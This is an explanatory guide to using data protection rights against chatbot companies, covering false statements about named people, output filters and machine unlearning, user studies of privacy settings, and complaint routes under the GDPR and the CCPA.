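He has a strong claim even if the weights contain nothing about him, because the answer itself gave false information about an identifiable man. According to PYMNTS's *European Data Protection Authorities to Investigate OpenAI's ChatGPT*, the European regulators' ChatGPT taskforce concluded in 2024 that warnings about ChatGPT's mistakes help people avoid misreading answers but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy. The dispute over weights matters more for the remedy than for the claim. On Hamburg's view, a filter that reliably stops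 the statement would be enough. If the weights do contain personal data, a regulator could demand a change to the model.

### Ways to stop the statement

| Method | What it removes | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The statement or name from answers | Low for names, higher for particular claims | Rewording; people with the same name; products without the filter |
| Removing a web source | One basis for answers that use search | Low | Copies elsewhere; the model misreads accurate pages |
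| Approximate unlearning | The model's tendency to give the information | Moderate, and repeated for each new model | Hidden traces; damage to other knowledge |
| Retraining without the data | The influence of the deleted text | Very high | Pages nobody found; invented statements |

The simplest output filter stops an answer when a certain name appears. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison. A name filter affects everyone who shares the name, and it also prevents ChatGPT from summarising harmless documents that contain it.

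A narrower filter would let ChatGPT discuss Holmen but check each draft answer for the claim that he committed a crime. A second model could do this, but it would require extra computing for every answer it checks. It can miss the claim when an answer never uses his name, for example in response to a question about "the father of three from Trondheim". The company would also have to keep a list of people and the false allegations against them, which is sensitive and would need protection. Even so, this kind of filter comes closest to what Olejnik and Schrems wanted.

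**Web sources.** If an answer cites a page, the best fix is to change that page, because other chatbots and search engines read it too. The runner can ask the site's owner to correct the report or add that the banned athlete is another woman. She can also ask the chatbot company to exclude the page from its searches. A corrected page may take time to reach the search index, and the chatbot may use copies on other sites instead. Asking for the removal of accurate pages is a bad way to fix a mix-up between two people, since Bernklau, for example, would have had to erase his own reporting.

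Approximate unlearning methods change the weights of a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the right next word more likely. One common family of unlearning methods reverses this for the text to be forgotten, while using a small sample of other text to keep the rest of the model's answers stable. If the reversal is too strong, the model loses other abilities, and if it is too weak, the model can still output the information.

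*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five unlearning methods erase personal details. The researchers combined 20 first names with 20 surnames to create 400 fictitious people, and gave each a year of birth, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number. They wrote four differently worded questions about each detail and trained a model until it had memorised all 6,400 question-and-answer pairs. They then applied the unlearning methods to part of the set and tried to recover the information.

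One unlearning method made the model answer direct questions about the "forgotten" postcodes with nonsense. The researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by choosing, for each character, the letter or digit the model scored as least likely. Unlearning had pushed the right character so far down the ranking that its low score identified it. The other methods showed similar weaknesses.

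The 97% is the highest result, and it comes from a setting that favoured the auditor, who had the model itself and knew what a postcode looks like. Someone typing questions into ChatGPT doesn't see these scores, so unlearning might protect Holmen from curious neighbours about as well as a filter does, but it would protect him much less in a model whose weights anyone can download. The test also used invented people, whereas real people's details are scattered over many pages and mixed with other facts. However, Hu and colleagues call their technique simple and expect better ones to recover more.

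Filters on prompts or answers leave the model's weights unchanged, so the information is still there for anyone with access to the model itself. It is therefore inaccurate for a company to tell a user it has "deleted" something when it has only added a filter.

Unlearning may suit an invented statement better than a memorised one. noyb asks OpenAI to fine-tune its model, which means training it further on selected examples. Those examples could teach it to answer that it has no reliable information about Holmen. An invented statement contains no secret to hide, so the weakness Hu and colleagues found matters less. But the training may not work for every wording of the question, and OpenAI would have to repeat it for each new model.

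Retraining a model from scratch without a person's data completely removes that data's influence, if the company finds all of it. Hu and colleagues call this computationally infeasible for large models, because a single request would mean repeating the whole training run.

In 2019, researchers in Canada and the United States proposed a way to retrain a model with less computation. They split the training data into separate parts, train a small model on each, and combine the models' answers. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model that used their data. If the company also saved that model at several points during training, it can restart from the last point before the data came in. This made deletion about 4.6 times faster than retraining everything on one small dataset, and about 2.5 times faster on another.

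Training a separate small model on each shard of the data saves less retraining when a person appears on many pages. If n pages are spread at random across S shards, the company can expect to retrain S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^n) models. With 20 shards, removing one page means retraining one model, but removing ten pages means retraining about eight. The company could avoid this by putting all the pages about a person in the same shard, if it knew which pages those were. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the text, which is a serious handicap because language models improve with more data. No major chatbot company is known to train its main models this way.

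Retraining would not have helped Holmen much either, because there was no page to remove that said he had killed his sons. Removing any pages that mentioned him might even have made ChatGPT guess more.

### Keeping a person out of the next model

A company can filter data before it trains its next model, which costs far less than retraining the last one. OpenAI agreed to do this after a Dutch complaint, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). The complainant's requests to OpenAI in June 2023 included a copy of all personal data used to train its models. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch regulator that October, and the case went to Ireland in April 2024.

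OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person. It can search the data for a specific identifier that it has verified, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about someone. It did not find the complainant's address. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The complainant did not reply to the regulator's last question, and the Commission closed the case in May 2025, almost two years after the original request.

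That precedent is useful for anyone with a distinctive email address or phone number, but much less useful for a name, especially a common one. A news report about Holmen would normally contain his name and town but not his email address, so a search for his email address would miss it. Deleting every page that contains a common name would also remove information about other people. OpenAI could search for the name together with the town and employer, but it apparently did not offer this to the Dutch complainant.

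### What to put in the request

The company's form lets a person describe a problem, but it does not ask which remedy she wants. If she leaves this open, she may get a block on her name. After saving the answer and checking where it came from, the runner could write the following in the field for reasons, or in an email that refers to the form:

1. Quote the false statement, give the date and the model if ChatGPT showed it, and state how many new chats repeated it.
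2. Give the true position with the best available evidence, and say that you ask for correction under Article 16 of the GDPR or, failing that, erasure under Article 17.
3. Ask the company to stop this particular statement in answers, and say whether you would accept a block on your whole name.
4. Ask whether the fix covers the app, web search and products that other companies build on the same models.
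5. Object under Article 21 to the use of your data in future training, and list the identifiers the company should search for.
6. Ask the company to explain what it changed, and whether it will repeat the fix for later models.

She should repeat the test, using several wordings, after the company replies and again when a new model comes out. If the false statement returns, she has reason to write to the company again and attach its earlier reply.

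## Whether people find, understand and use the controls

Few people will send a chatbot company a formal request. For most users, the right to deletion means using a delete button and the right to object means using a switch in the settings, so these rights do little for someone who can't use the controls. A company that relies on its settings to meet its duties under Article 12 of the GDPR therefore needs settings that people can use.

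A usable control has to meet four conditions. If the runner in Lyon wants ChatGPT to forget her irregular heartbeat, she has to know that ChatGPT keeps memories separately from her chats, find the list of memories, and understand that deleting an entry leaves the original chat in place. The deletion then has to do what she expected.

### Knowing that the data exist

Memory is easy to overlook because ChatGPT has saved most memories without the user asking. In *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people with an average age of 22.6 on a Chinese university campus. All but one had used ChatGPT. Twenty-eight did not know that chatbots were using memories, 30 had never noticed the notification that appears when a chatbot adds one, and 35 had never opened the panel for managing them. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything.

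Since then, ChatGPT has largely replaced the list of saved memories with a summary that it rewrites in the background. The summary is easier to read, but users have fewer chances to notice that ChatGPT has remembered something, so the share who don't know about memory could now be higher or lower.

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Before the survey, 76% had heard that companies might train models on chats, but only 40% had heard that their staff might read them. When the survey described staff reading chats, 91% thought it possible. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 3,270 UK adults and also found that many did not know how companies used their data or that they could opt out.

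*Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 people, mostly university students and staff. According to its abstract, 76% of chatbot users lack a basic understanding of privacy risks. Some accounts repeat this figure, sometimes crediting it to Malki and colleagues, whose paper doesn't contain it. The study's own results section doesn't report it either. The only match is in the answers to a question about how people protect themselves when using chatbots, where 32% did nothing and 44% took only limited steps, a total of 76%. When asked why sharing information with a chatbot could be risky, 93% gave at least one of the reasons the researchers were looking for. The 76% figure is therefore better evidence of what people do than of what they understand.

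### Finding the control

In the survey by Malki and colleagues, about half of the participants knew they could delete their chat history, 47% knew they could export it, and 29% knew they could opt out of training. About 31% had deleted their history, and only 15 people (7%) had opted out of training.

The number of clicks probably explains little of the difference. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat takes three clicks and switching off training takes at least four. But the chat menu is always in view, while the training switch is on a settings page that users have no reason to open unless they already suspect it is there.

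*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested this more directly. Ten computer science students at an American university used a working imitation of ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as classifying emails and searching a housing contract. The documents contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers. The researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, nobody looked for the training or memory settings, although both were available from the profile icon, as in ChatGPT.

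In the second session, one to four days later, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain personal details. It offered to mask them and had shortcuts to the two settings. Eight of the ten students explored the settings, and five used at least one. Because the session with the panel always came second, some of the change could be due to practice or to students guessing the study's purpose. Still, none of these students, who might one day build chatbots, looked for the settings without a shortcut.

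Wording can also discourage people from using a control they have found. One student said she would opt out of training, but after opening the setting and reading the description, which was copied from ChatGPT, she decided to go on sharing. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues note that the description emphasises the benefits of sharing and does not immediately mention any privacy risk. One student's change of mind is weak evidence, but it fits King and colleagues' objection to the label on ChatGPT's training switch.

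Company records could show how many users change each setting, but the published figures don't show this. If close to 31% of ChatGPT's users delete chats, the 752,000 deletion requests OpenAI counted in 2024 are far too few to include everyone who pressed "Delete".

### Understanding what it does

Malki and colleagues showed participants an invented settings page and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would not train on their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought opting out would have no effect. With only three answers to choose from, some of the 54% were probably guessing.

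The 36% are making a risky mistake, because someone who believes that opting out applies retroactively may share a diagnosis now and plan to withdraw it later. The 10% who expect opting out to have no effect have no reason to do it.

People also seem to have a vague idea of what training is. Only 9% of participants were quite or very concerned about a company training on their chats, but 42% were that concerned about a skilled user forcing a chatbot to reveal other people's data and chat history. Training on chats helps make such a leak possible. Malki and colleagues suspect that many people take "training" to mean ordinary product improvement, and the gap between the two answers supports this.

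Two students in the American experiment switched memory off, and neither was sure what effect that would have. Some of this confusion came from the experiment's imitation of ChatGPT, which, unlike ChatGPT itself, forgot earlier messages in the same conversation once memory was off.

### Getting the expected result

Malki and colleagues also asked when various things would happen after a user deleted her chats or account.

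| What participants expected | After deleting all chats | After deleting the account | What OpenAI's policy or the technology implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company permanently deletes the chats at once | 76% | 71% | Within 30 days, with exceptions |
| The model loses what it learned from the chats, at once or within days | 43% | 46% | Deletion does not change the model |
| The model never loses what it learned | 47% | 46% | Correct for models already trained |

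Only 3% expected the company to delete the chats "within weeks", the answer closest to OpenAI's 30-day limit. The delay makes no practical difference to most people, but it mattered in 2025, when a court order stopped OpenAI from erasing chats that users had already deleted. The mistake about models is more serious, because nothing the user does afterwards will fix it.

Malki and colleagues suggest moving deleted chats to a separate area that marks them as scheduled for permanent deletion and explains why the company still has them. This would correct the misunderstanding when it arises and give users a date to cite if they later complain.

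Trust in a control can make people less careful. One student in the American experiment stopped masking personal details after he opted out of training and switched off memory, because he believed the company would keep its promise. In the real ChatGPT, rating an answer would have overridden his opt-out for that conversation. Another student who opted out made the safer assumption that her information might still be used.

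### Do people simply not mind?

Low use of the controls may mean that people are satisfied or don't care. Some of the evidence supports this. In the British survey, 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned about training on chats. Of the 61 people who knew about the opt-out, no more than 15 had used it, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. (The paper puts the number who had not used it at 41, but with only 15 opt-outs in the whole survey it must be at least 46.)

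*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) cites earlier research in which chatbot users were less concerned about privacy than non-users and accepted more leakage in return for more useful answers. Seven of the ten American students gave usefulness as a reason for keeping memory on. One made a considered choice to leave training on because he had already masked most of the important details.

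Other results are hard to reconcile with user satisfaction. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. On average, they doubted that their conversations would stay private. They also said they would not give a chatbot access to their emails, search history or device, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month.

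People who tell a chatbot a secret may still mind who reads it. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had felt empathy from a chatbot, all of whom had used one for therapy or companionship. Almost all regarded the empathy as a programmed imitation, but they still disclosed more than they otherwise would have because the chatbot was helpful and seemed to understand them. Some raised privacy worries before the interviewers mentioned the subject, and participants asked for safer handling of these conversations.

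Resignation can also look like indifference. One participant in the British survey wrote that even people who avoid chatbots are "still hoovered up as a data point". But only 14 of the 151 people who gave usable written answers expressed such cynicism or distrust, so resignation probably explains the inaction of only a minority of those who do nothing.

Indifference plausibly explains much of the low opt-out rate, at least among people who think of training as product improvement, but it does not explain the mistakes about deletion well. People who delete their chats have shown that they care what happens to those chats, and they may still wrongly believe that deletion also removes them from the trained model. If companies asked a neutral question about training at sign-up and published how many people refused, it would be easier to tell indifference from ignorance.

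### Small samples, imitations and stated preferences

Small studies can reveal problems but give only rough estimates of how common they are. If Zhang and colleagues had drawn their 40 people at random, finding that 28 did not know about memory would be compatible with a true share of about 53% to 83%. For a result seen in five of ten students, the range is 19% to 81%. The finding that none of the ten looked for the settings would be compatible with up to about 30% of users doing so.

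The British survey shows that few people opt out (roughly 4% to 11%), but it is too small to show who they are. Malki and colleagues estimate that the odds of opting out are 17.8 times higher for people who use several chatbots, but this estimate is based on 15 people.

None of these samples was random either. Zhang and colleagues interviewed mostly students, and about 70% of the British participants had a university degree. Ive and colleagues think their participants, who came from computer science circles, represent an upper limit on privacy awareness. If so, the general public probably knows less than these studies suggest.

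Imitations can make people either less or more careful than they would normally be. Revealing an invented social security number carries no risk, so the American students may have been more careless than they would be with their own. But a researcher was recording their screens while they thought aloud, which may have made them more careful. Ive and colleagues told participants that their chats would stay on local computers and be anonymised, so their results apply to people who have reason to feel safe and are weaker evidence of how people treat a commercial chatbot.

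Surveys also record what people say they do. In the British survey, 24% claimed to have read a chatbot's privacy policy. Malki and colleagues cite another UK study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked on privacy policies. The two groups differ, but the true figure is probably well below 24%, and some participants in the British survey may have counted a help page as a policy. The refusals in the American survey are also weak evidence of what people would do, because the subscription was hypothetical.

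### Designs that changed behaviour

When Malki and colleagues asked for ideas, 37 participants proposed design changes, including settings that are easier to find, scheduled automatic deletion of chats, a way to change the training choice during a conversation, and access to any profile the company has built. Researchers have tested a few related designs.

In the American experiment, no students masked any details without the warning panel, but with it three of the ten masked everything it flagged and five masked some of it. The panel also encouraged students to rely on it. Four other students noticed sensitive details it had missed, such as a bank account number, or realised there might be some, and did nothing about them. Only one looked for such details and removed them.

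Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, surveyed the same ten students before the sessions and again at least a week afterwards. The number who mentioned masking individual details as a way to protect themselves rose from three to ten. The number who mentioned opting out of training fell from two to one, even though eight had explored the settings. The students remembered the action they had performed repeatedly on their own messages, but a shortcut to a settings page had almost no lasting effect. For a control that people need to use only once, it may be better to ask them at the right moment than to rely on them to remember where it is.

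Letting people review a conversation after it ends can also help them remove personal details, provided that they get help. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had 188 people discuss their use of AI in job interviews with a research chatbot. One group could not edit the transcript, another could edit it freely, and a third got suggestions from an AI model that highlighted identifying details and offered replacements, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". The suggestions significantly reduced the amount of identifying information, and the answers remained about as clear and relevant. Free editing sometimes made the privacy problem worse because people added new details. All three groups reported a similar sense of control, so that measure alone would not have shown which design protected them.

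Zhang and colleagues also tested MemoAnalyzer, a browser add-on that shows users what a model could infer about them from their messages and memories. It colours the most sensitive items red, and when users click on one, it displays the text behind the inference so that they can change or delete it. Over five days, 36 people used the add-on, a copy of ChatGPT's memory feature at the time, and a version with no automatic memory, in which they saved and pasted their own notes.

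The researchers then had AI models try to infer private facts from the records of 25 participants. GPT-4o found 22.3% fewer facts with the add-on than with the ChatGPT-style memory, but only 4.6% fewer than with the manual version. These figures imply that it found about 19% fewer facts with the manual version, which has no automatic memory, than with the ChatGPT-style memory. Participants spent about 30 seconds per task managing their privacy with the add-on, compared with 24 seconds with the ChatGPT-style memory.

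The test somewhat favoured the add-on, because GPT-4o both flagged the private facts for users and counted those that remained. A second model, Qwen-72B, also found significantly fewer private facts. Zhang and colleagues report a significant difference for a third, smaller model, but their test statistic (F = 2.67) is below the usual 5% threshold of about 3.2. The add-on's main advantage over the manual version is that users keep automatic memory while disclosing no more, and probably slightly less, than they would without it.

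## What to do when a request is refused or ignored

If a chatbot company ignores or refuses a written request, people in the EU can complain to a regulator, sue the company, or both. Complaints are free but can take years to resolve. Californians can complain to two state authorities, but the CCPA lets them sue only over certain data breaches.

### The steps in Europe

Suppose the runner in Lyon wrote to OpenAI on April 10, asking it to confirm that it had erased the chat about her heartbeat, and had received no answer by May 10.

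| Step | When | Cost | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated written request | April 10 | Free | One month, or three if the company extends the deadline |
| Reminder citing the missed deadline | Mid-May | Free | Two weeks is a fair limit |
| Complaint to the company's data protection officer | End of May | Free | Two weeks is a fair limit |
| Complaint to a regulator (Article 77) | Mid-June | Free | News within three months; a decision may take years |
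| Court claim (Article 79) | Any time after the missed deadline | Court and lawyers' fees | Months to years |

The reminder should give the date of the original request, state that the month allowed by Article 12 has passed, and set a date for the answer. It should also state that it is not a new request, so that the company has no excuse to restart the month. A deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day, so she should wait a day or two after the month ends before sending the reminder.

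A data protection officer is someone a large company appoints to monitor its compliance with the GDPR. The company may not instruct the officer on how to do this work. Writing to the officer helps most when support staff have treated a legal request as a routine ticket. The officer's address is usually in the privacy policy. The GDPR does not require this step, and it is of little use if the company has already explained why it refused the request.

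The runner can complain to the regulator where she lives, where she works or where the breach took place. For her, that is the CNIL in France, which expects people to have written to the company first. She deals with the CNIL in French, but the regulator in the country of the company's main EU office leads the investigation. If that regulator decides to reject her complaint, the CNIL issues the decision, so she can challenge it in a French court. She can also go to court if she hears nothing about her complaint for three months.

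Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for most chatbot companies. According to a judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as OpenAI's European establishment on February 15, 2024. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* lists Google, Meta and Microsoft among the other companies the Commission oversees. Anthropic and X also have Irish companies that are responsible for Europeans' data. DeepSeek had no EU office as of 2025, so any national regulator could act against it directly, as Italy's did that January.

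She can sue in France or Ireland without waiting for the regulator, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 (C-132/21) that people may pursue a complaint and a lawsuit at the same time. A court can order the company to answer and, under Article 82, award compensation for harm. But she would probably need a lawyer and might have to pay some of OpenAI's costs if she lost, which is a lot to risk over a missing confirmation. A lawsuit makes more sense for someone like Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. Non-profit groups can also complain or sue on a person's behalf, and noyb filed a complaint for Holmen.

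British users can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. Since June 2026, companies have had to run their own procedure for data protection complaints in Britain and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

### What evidence to keep

The regulator will see only what the runner sends and what the company chooses to add. She should keep these items outside her chatbot account, since closing the account would delete them:

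- The request as she sent it, with the date, the address and any ticket number. If she used a web form, she should take a screenshot before and after submitting it.
- Every reply, including automatic ones, and a note of any identity check and when she completed it.
- Dated screenshots of the setting, memory or answer she is complaining about.
- Her export, if the complaint is that something is missing from it.
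- For a false statement in ChatGPT's answers, her notes from testing it in new chats.

She should black out anything in these documents that the regulator does not need, because it will normally pass the complaint on to the company. If the dispute is about whether her diagnosis is still in ChatGPT's memory, the regulator does not need her cardiologist's full report.

### Which refusals hold up

| Reason the company gives | Sound if | Weak if |
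|---|---|---|
| Unverified identity | The request came from an unknown address and the sender ignored a reasonable question | The person offered to sign in to the account |
| Excessive request | The person keeps repeating the request without a new reason, or the company can prove bad faith | It is a first request from a real user, or something has changed since the last one |
| Other people's rights | The company blacks out their details | The company withholds the whole copy |
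| Legal claims | The company refuses to erase specific data that it needs for a lawsuit | The company uses the lawsuit to refuse access |
| "Technically impossible" | The company shows that it cannot tell which data are about the person | The company leaves a false statement in place and offers no other remedy |

**Identity.** A company that promptly asks for proof of identity can generally pause the one-month deadline until it gets an answer. The runner should reply at once, even if she thinks the question is unnecessary, because not replying gives the company a good reason to close the request.

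The exception for legal claims in Article 17 allows a company to keep data, but the company must still comply with Article 15. OpenAI could therefore have refused to erase a chat because of the New York Times order, but it would still have had to tell the user that it held the chat and why.

**Excessive requests.** In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice held (C-526/24) that a company may refuse even a first access request as excessive if the person makes it only to obtain compensation. A man living in Austria had subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for his data less than two weeks later. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*, the optician refused because the man was known for subscribing to newsletters, requesting his data and then seeking compensation for the refusal.

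The company has to prove the abusive intent. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU* describes this burden as high, but notes that media reports or blog posts about a person's serial requests can count as evidence. datenschutz-notizen's *When access requests become abusive* also expects few companies to meet it. A chatbot company would struggle to do so against someone who had used the service for months. Unlike the optician's customer, who had given the optician little more than an entry on a web form, she would have good reason to wonder what the company had done with her chats.

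People may still ask for their data for reasons unrelated to privacy. In October 2023 the same court ruled (C-307/22) that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records without giving reasons, even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. The runner could therefore request her chats to use as evidence in a dispute with her employer.

A company that refuses a valid request may also have to pay compensation. E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* explains that the Brillen Rottler judgment confirms that a breach of the right of access can by itself support a claim. The person must still show that the refusal caused actual damage, such as distress or a missed deadline.

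Companies say a request is **"technically impossible"** mostly when it concerns false statements in a model's answers. The Italian regulator did not accept technical limits as a reason to do nothing. In its 2023 order, described below, it told OpenAI to offer people a way to have wrong statements corrected or, if the technology did not allow that, to have their data erased. The runner can use the same argument to ask OpenAI to remove the doping claim if it cannot correct it, and she can ask it to explain which methods it tried.

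### The California route

A Californian whose request fails should first write back, citing the 45-day limit and asking which exception the company relies on. She can write sooner if the company has not confirmed receiving the request within 10 business days. The CCPA gives her no right to an internal appeal, unlike the privacy laws of several other states. If the company refuses to correct information about her health, she can ask it to keep a short written statement from her with the record.

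She can then complain online to CalPrivacy or the state Attorney General for free. Neither acts as her lawyer or has to take up her case. A sworn complaint to CalPrivacy, meaning one she signs under penalty of perjury, is better because the agency must then tell her in writing what it has done or plans to do, and why. It doesn't have to do this for an anonymous complaint.

The CCPA lets people sue only when a company's poor security exposes certain kinds of unencrypted data, such as a social security number or login details. As of 2025, statutory damages were $107 to $799 per person for each incident. A user cannot sue under the CCPA because OpenAI ignored her deletion request, and she cannot use that violation as the basis for a lawsuit under a different law. Fines of up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if it was intentional, go to the state.

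CalPrivacy's published cases have so far concerned other industries, but some involve problems that chatbot users also face. In March 2025 it fined the carmaker Honda $632,500, partly for demanding too much personal information from people who wanted to opt out of the sale of their data. In May 2025 it fined the clothing company Todd Snyder $345,178 for similar demands and for an opt-out tool that had not worked for 40 days. The agency rejected the company's attempt to blame its software supplier. A Californian who cannot get a chatbot company's privacy form to work could cite the Todd Snyder case.

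The state also runs a deletion tool called DROP, which sends one request to every registered data broker. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. DROP doesn't cover chats that a company collected directly from its own users.

### What regulators have done about chatbots

| Case | Did it concern access, correction or deletion? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order to OpenAI, April 2023 | Yes: tools for correction, erasure and objection | OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks |
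| Olejnik's complaint in Poland, August 2023 | Yes: access and correction | No published decision |
| Dutch complaint about training data, October 2023 | Yes: access | Settled through Ireland in May 2025 |
| noyb's complaint about Schrems's birth date, April 2024 | Yes: access and correction | In Ireland, no published decision |
| Ireland's court action over Grok, August 2024 | No: training on public posts | X agreed to stop using the posts concerned |
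| Italy's fine for OpenAI, December 2024 | Not directly | Rome court annulled it in March 2026 |
| noyb's complaint for Holmen, March 2025 | Yes: accuracy and erasure | In Ireland, no published decision |

The Italian order got the fastest results. On March 20, 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case on its own initiative after press reports (Garante, 2024). On March 30 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there.

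The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* listed nine measures for OpenAI to take, seven of them by April 30 as a condition for suspending its ban on ChatGPT. OpenAI had to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a tool to object to the use of their data for training and a tool to have wrong information corrected or erased. It also had to give users an easy way to keep their chats out of training if it relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28.

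The threat of losing a whole country's users clearly helped, and no individual complainant can make it. But the order required OpenAI only to provide the tools, and the Garante lifted the ban before anyone could know how well they worked, which was the subject of Olejnik's complaint that August.

The Garante's €15 million fine, announced on December 20, 2024, did little for the rights to access, correction and deletion. It was for not reporting the March 2023 fault, training models without first identifying a legal basis, informing people poorly, lacking age checks and not running the information campaign that the Garante had ordered. An academic report by Chiara (2025) also lists a breach of the GDPR's duty of accuracy, which is the closest the decision came to correction, but the Rome court's list does not include that duty.

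The Tribunale di Roma annulled the decision on March 18, 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the case once Ireland recognised OpenAI's Dublin company in February 2024, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that were already complete by then. The court found no legal basis for that distinction and did not rule on OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal.

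According to PPC Land, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga warn that the Irish regulator may have no power over what OpenAI did before February 2024 either, which would leave nobody able to punish it. They also fear that other foreign companies will copy the sequence, launching first and opening an Irish office once investigations begin. The ruling comes from a single judge, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. If other countries' courts adopt the reasoning, it could hinder Olejnik's complaint, which was pending in Poland in February 2024.

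Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count omits the Garante's €5 million fine in 2025 against Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika. Like the fine it includes, that one was about legal basis, transparency and age checks.

Much therefore depends on the Irish regulator, whose record worries privacy groups. noyb complained about Meta on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and in January 2025 the EU's General Court was still ruling on how far the regulator had to investigate. PPC Land cites noyb's figure that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large companies. This is weaker evidence that the regulator is unwilling to act than it seems, because companies need not pay while they appeal. For someone who wants a copy of her data or a false statement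 removed, the speed of decisions on individual complaints matters far more than fines. None of the complaints in the table has led to a published ruling.

The Dutch complaint is a more realistic guide to what a complainant can expect. It ended in a settlement after almost two years, with no finding on whether OpenAI had broken the law. A separate EU regulation should speed up cross-border complaints from April 2027. It will generally give the lead regulator 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for complex cases.

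In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how organisations handle deletion requests, in a joint exercise run by the European Data Protection Board. They found that some organisations had trouble deleting data from backups and some relied on weak anonymisation instead of deletion. Both problems matter for chatbots, but the exercise covered organisations of every kind and does not show how OpenAI or Google performs.

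### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. It would make some of the refusals described above easier to defend, but none of the changes applies yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own, which Rudl (2026) expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Once Parliament has a position, the two institutions must negotiate a common text.

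**Access requests.** The Commission proposed letting companies refuse an access request if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also wanted to lower the standard of proof, so that a company would need only reasonable grounds to believe a request is excessive. The Council also wants to make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but its press release does not specify how much easier (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

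The Commission's wording would go well beyond the Brillen Rottler ruling. The optician's customer in that case allegedly wanted only a refusal he could sue over, but the phrase "other than the protection of their data" could also cover the dental patient's purpose, or that of the runner collecting evidence against her employer. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Omnibus would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Some people do abuse the right of access, but the court has already given companies a way to refuse their requests.

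The Council's new Article 88bis would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Companies already do so for training, but whether this is legal is disputed. Cornelißen explains that a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and that the right to object would apply to AI processing whatever its legal basis.

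The governments changed their minds. In April 2026 they opposed a similar article in the Commission's proposal, and Agence Europe treated the matter as settled in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister speaking for the Council presidency, defended the October text, saying it would cut compliance costs and encourage innovation without giving up existing policy goals, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

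noyb objects that the text would allow companies to do almost anything with personal data "in the context of AI". In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group argues that the commercial interests of AI companies would generally outweigh users' rights, including for people who were never their customers and for data that they entered decades ago. It also expects the change to favour American and Chinese companies, because few European ones have as much data or money. It dismisses the Council's safeguards because the right to object and the duty to comply with the GDPR exist already.

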